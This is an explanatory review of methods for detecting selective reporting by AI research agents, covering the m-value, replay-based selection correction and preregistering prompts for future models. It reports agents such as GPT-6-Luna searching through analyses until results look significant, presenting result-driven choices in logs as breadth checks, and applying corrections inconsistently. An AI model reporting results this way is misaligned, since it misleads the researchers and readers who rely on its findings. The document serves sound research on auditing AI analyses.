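Agents don't always hide bad results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents reported negative findings, though their experiments were too small to support those findings, and responded to criticism by adding caveats.

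### Selection that the log leaves out

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the complete logs and code of any research that an AI system conducts by itself. This would help, but authors can edit logs. Luo and colleagues edited logs when they added flaws to their test projects, and someone else could remove flaws in the same way.

A better record makes such changes harder to hide. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had its agent keep records that it could add to but not rewrite. The agent had to save each plan before the experiments that used it and mark whether each claim was exploratory. The record also included every request to a language model and a digital fingerprint of each file.

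Even a perfect record of one run doesn't show what happened in the others. Someone who tests a useless method in ten independent runs, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result to submit.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can also cherry-pick finished papers, by submitting many AI-written ones for peer review and announcing only the acceptances. Some developers give the full count. The AI Scientist v2's developers entered three papers for the workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of the team's four research ideas failed and that the team published the fourth.

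To catch people who don't disclose their other runs, a journal would need a count of the runs from someone else. Authors could register each run before it starts, or the company that hosts the model could confirm how many there were, much as Chatbot Arena could say how many versions a developer had tested. Neither would cover a model running on the author's own computers. A journal without a reliable count could still rerun the agent several times and see how unusual the submitted result is.

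## Measuring selection in an AI agent's result: comparison with other analyses and replay

In 2026 researchers published two ways to measure selection by rerunning an agent. The *m-value* shows where a reported result falls among the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data. With *replay*, a researcher gives the same agent different samples of the data and checks whether it still chooses the same analysis when the result is less favourable.

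### The m-value

A p-value describes imaginary repetitions of a study in which the analysis stays the same and the data vary. For the m-value, Miao and colleagues keep the data the same and vary the analysis. They estimate it with a procedure they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, and of one with no stated belief.
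2. Several agents work from each description. The logs keep every analysis they try, not just the one they report.
3. AI reviewers repair faulty analyses or remove them.
4. The researchers compare the reported result with the results that remain.

If T is the result of a randomly chosen acceptable analysis and t₀ is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀).

The doubling puts m on the same scale as an ordinary two-sided p-value. Suppose 40 analyses of a school breakfast programme survive the review. A paper reports that the programme raised test scores, with a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.9. Three of the 40 analyses have a z of 2.9 or more, so m = 2 × 3/40 = 0.15. The reported result is fairly high for this set of analyses, but not unusual. If researchers chose which analysis to report at random, m would fall below 0.05 about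 5% of the time.

For the immigration question, this left the 4,392 analyses mentioned earlier, out of more than 6,000, and 71% of them were negative. The whole set cost about $100, and researchers can use it to check any published claim on the same question and data. It also gives a specification curve without anyone listing the options by hand. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have reported either a strong negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

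Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 results from 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

It could also mean that people use different methods from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used. The human results are also not independent. Each team supplied about 21 on average, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme results. The choice of AI agent seems to matter less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with OpenAI's Codex, the human results' m-values fell in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93).

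### Replay

Three economists, Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich, introduced replay in *Inference after coding agents* in November 2026. It relies on two differences between agents and people: an agent can start again with no memory of its earlier run, and it leaves behind code that carries out its chosen analysis. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, p.
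2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if the code gives a p-value of p or lower, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. Fresh copies of the agent receive subsamples of both kinds, one each, with the original instructions. Each copy chooses its own analysis.
4. Each copy then reads a description of the original analysis and states whether its own has the same statistical model and tests the same hypothesis.

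Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent picks the original analysis again, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones. If there is no real effect, a fraction p of all datasets would be favourable. The agent would then pick the analysis with an overall probability of p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀. The *selection multiplier*, λ, compares how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable with how often it picks it overall:

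λ = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

corrected p-value = λ × p.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02 and picks the same analysis on 30% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the unfavourable ones. Out of 1,000 datasets with no effect, 20 would be favourable and 980 unfavourable. The agent would report this analysis for 6 of the 20 and 98 of the 980. So 6 of its 104 reports, or 5.8%, would have a p-value of 0.02 or lower. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.058, which is the reported value times a multiplier of 2.9. If the agent picked the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier would be 1.

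The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation did not match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile them. The economists now update such numbers in the documentation to match. They also never draw the same person twice, because an agent might react to duplicates.

### Datasets with no effect

To test the method, the economists simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The trial measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after both 6 and 12 months, and the programme affected none of them. The economists asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding".

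| Agent | Reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% of datasets |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If an agent tested each of the 18 measurements once and they were independent, it would find at least one significant effect 60% of the time. The measurements are related, so the true figure is probably lower. GPT-6-Luna must therefore have searched further, for example through subgroups or sets of control variables. The word "compelling" in the instructions encouraged this, although the agents were also instructed to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

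The economists measured the effect of the correction only for GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays for each dataset, 5.1% of its results stayed significant, which is about what a valid test should give. The typical multiplier was 19, because the agent picked its original analysis again on 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay picked the original analysis, so the method could not produce an estimate and treated the result as not significant. Some of the false findings therefore disappeared only because there was no estimate.

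The correction worked about as well on data from three published experiments. The economists had shuffled the treatment among participants or invented one that nobody received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these datasets, and 5.9% stayed significant after correction.

Replay also misses some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 9.6 percentage points, the corrected test found an effect in 88% of datasets, compared with 99% for a test chosen in advance. With a rise of 6.2 points, the figures were 49.5% and 79%.

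### Minimum wages and immigration

In a well-known 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in Pennsylvania. When given the original data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had increased employment by about three full-time workers per restaurant (p = 0.025).

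The agent picked this analysis again on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). That gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the evidence is borderline. Card and Krueger's own analysis was similar and had p = 0.055.

The replays also show which choices the agent used. It could measure employment in several ways, for example by counting all employees or only full-time ones. It chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not.

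Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same task. It explained that, having looked at about 30 results, it would not lead with the most compelling one. It often recognised the famous study, but disguising the data hardly changed its multiplier. But it reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so an agent that passes on one task can't be trusted on the next without another test.

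For the immigration data, the economists wrote a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted to "lead with the most compelling finding". GPT-6-Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions and got a negative estimate for each. It reported the one about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). In its log, it had described looking at the other questions as a check on breadth rather than a decision driven by results.

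Replay gave a different picture. On random sets of 16 of the 46 countries, the agent picked this analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. So

λ = 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 2.42,

and the corrected p-value is 0.030. Selection had exaggerated the evidence, but the result stayed significant. It is still only a correlation between countries' immigration levels and their residents' opinions.

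### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked. Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while replay raised the original p-value to 0.053.

Such a correction is valid only if someone fixes the list of tests before seeing the data. The list must also include every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had been different, which is Gelman and Loken's point about forking paths. GPT-6.1-Sol counted only the analyses it ran. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 on the subsamples, and in at least a quarter of the replays it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across the replays, the economists found 129 different analyses. Correcting for all of them would raise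 the p-value to 1, even though the agent's choice of this analysis depended only moderately on its result.

The agents also applied their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings, while the other three corrected nearly all of theirs. None of the four ever gave the corrected figure as the p-value of its main finding, and only 7% to 25% of their reports on significant findings mentioned it in the opening.

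In another simulation, the programme had a real effect and GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis on 49 datasets. It corrected for 18 tests on 40 of the datasets and made no correction on the other nine, so whether a finding was statistically significant depended partly on whether the model happened to apply a correction.

### What each method misses

The m-value does not flag GPT-6-Luna's immigration result as unusual. The economists compared the result with 811 analyses from 60 runs of the same agent, with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral requests. About 12% were at least as negative, which gives m = 0.23. Negative results are common in these data, so the agent could pick the clearest of six results without reporting anything unusual, and only replay showed that its choice depended on the result.

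One of the human results had a z-statistic of −12.2. Only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative, so its m-value is 0.03. Replay can't be used on this result because nobody can erase a research team's memory and ask it to start again with different data.

Replay can also miss an unusual result from an AI agent. Suppose an agent always measures immigration by recent arrivals and uses the same survey question. It would pick the same analysis on every subsample, so its multiplier would be 1 however extreme the result was. The m-value could flag this result, but a low m-value doesn't show that anyone chose the analysis for its outcome, since this agent would have used the same analysis whatever the result.

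The costs differ too. If each replay cost $1.68, the price of a run in Miao and colleagues' experiment, 640 replays would cost about $1,100 and check only one result.

### Who decides which analyses are acceptable

An m-value depends on which analyses are included in the comparison. In the breakfast example, suppose the researchers add 40 analyses by agents that strongly believe in the programme, and nine of these have a z of 2.9 or more. The m-value rises from 0.15 to 2 × 12/80 = 0.30, although neither the data nor the paper has changed. Someone has to decide which beliefs to include and how many agents should hold each one.

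Newer models may not respond to these beliefs at all. When the economists repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents with opposite beliefs again reported opposite results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. This is a problem for the m-value, which uses opposing beliefs to make agents explore more of the possible analyses.

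The reviewers who remove faulty analyses also affect the comparison. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone chooses, and that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data. In their experiment, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 18% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of those by Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better work, but an auditor might also overlook mistakes it would make itself. Miao and colleagues reduced this risk by having an OpenAI model review the work of an Anthropic one, but they describe that model's agreement with the human reviewers as only moderate.

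Both methods can miss an error that affects every analysis. The economists found that the data file Miao and colleagues had published assigned respondents to the wrong countries. They suspect the error arose when someone prepared the file for publication, and the results were similar after they rebuilt it. But agents working from a faulty file would all inherit its errors. The reviewers would probably not notice, because they saw only summaries of the analyses and were told not to judge the data.

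An extreme result can be correct. If 98 of 100 accepted analyses of shoe size and reading left out the children's age, the two correct ones would have m-values of 0.04 or less. A low m-value is therefore a reason to check what an analysis did differently before deciding whether to reject it.

Bertran and colleagues tried a narrower comparison that avoids some of these problems. They gave agents the choices that one human team had documented in the study of football referees and let the agents decide the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices mattered little. The comparison does not test the documented choices.

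Replay needs no list of acceptable analyses, but it relies on other assumptions. The p-value must be valid for the chosen analysis, and the agent must recognise when two analyses are the same. The agent's choices must also depend on the results in much the same way in a subsample as in the full data. The agent may notice an effect among 2,000 people but miss it among 200, and running more replays doesn't fix this. Larger subsamples reduce that problem, but they overlap more with the original data, so they are less like fresh datasets. The immigration example used more than a third of the countries in each subsample, although the mathematical guarantee assumes that subsamples are a small fraction of the data.

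### When a person rewrites the prompt

The correction covers only the agent's selection, so it is enough only if the user wrote the instructions without looking at the data. Suppose a user asks how the minimum wage affected employment, and the agent finds no significant effect. The user then asks about part-time workers, and finally about part-time workers at one restaurant chain, where p = 0.03. Replay would start from that last request, so it couldn't repeat the user's selection. The agent would run the requested analysis on nearly every subsample, so the multiplier would be close to 1 and the p-value would stay at about 0.03.

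The m-value could detect this only if the final result were extreme. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. In this example, the last prompt alone would look like a precise question planned in advance, so readers would need the earlier prompts too.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of texts. They can then reword the prompt until the labels support their claim. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because they can try every prompt on the model before they register one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a different order:

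1. Develop the prompt and settings on current models.
2. Register them publicly, together with the statistical test and a precise rule for which future models qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Thomas and her colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, though presumably it had written none of them. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

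| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |

They also followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The food diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random would reach the 53% threshold on 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings (24%) reached it. Hacks reached it again on the next model 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other combination. Most hacks were probably lucky results that would not have lasted anyway (regression to the mean). The protocol still removed the advantage of picking a lucky result, but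 this task provides little evidence about prompts that truly bias a model.

The peer reviews are more informative. Only 12% of all combinations reached the bar in them, but 26% of the hacks reached it again on the next model. Some prompts and settings seem to have a bias that carries over from one model to the next, and the protocol protects less well against those.

A dishonest researcher could also register whichever combination had worked best so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of such attempts, or at least half when only one company's models qualified, though some of the single-company figures are based on very few cases. Thomas and colleagues also created food diary data with real differences, and the next model detected them about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

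The main drawback is the wait, which had a median of about 10 days. Researchers also commit to a model whose quality and price they don't know, so they need to register minimum standards for it. Waiting without registering would not help much, since four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one of the 11 combinations. As with any preregistration, someone could also secretly register many versions and report only the one that worked.

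The protocol was designed for models that label data. A new agent that receives an existing dataset and is free to choose its own regression can select a favourable result, just as the original agent could.
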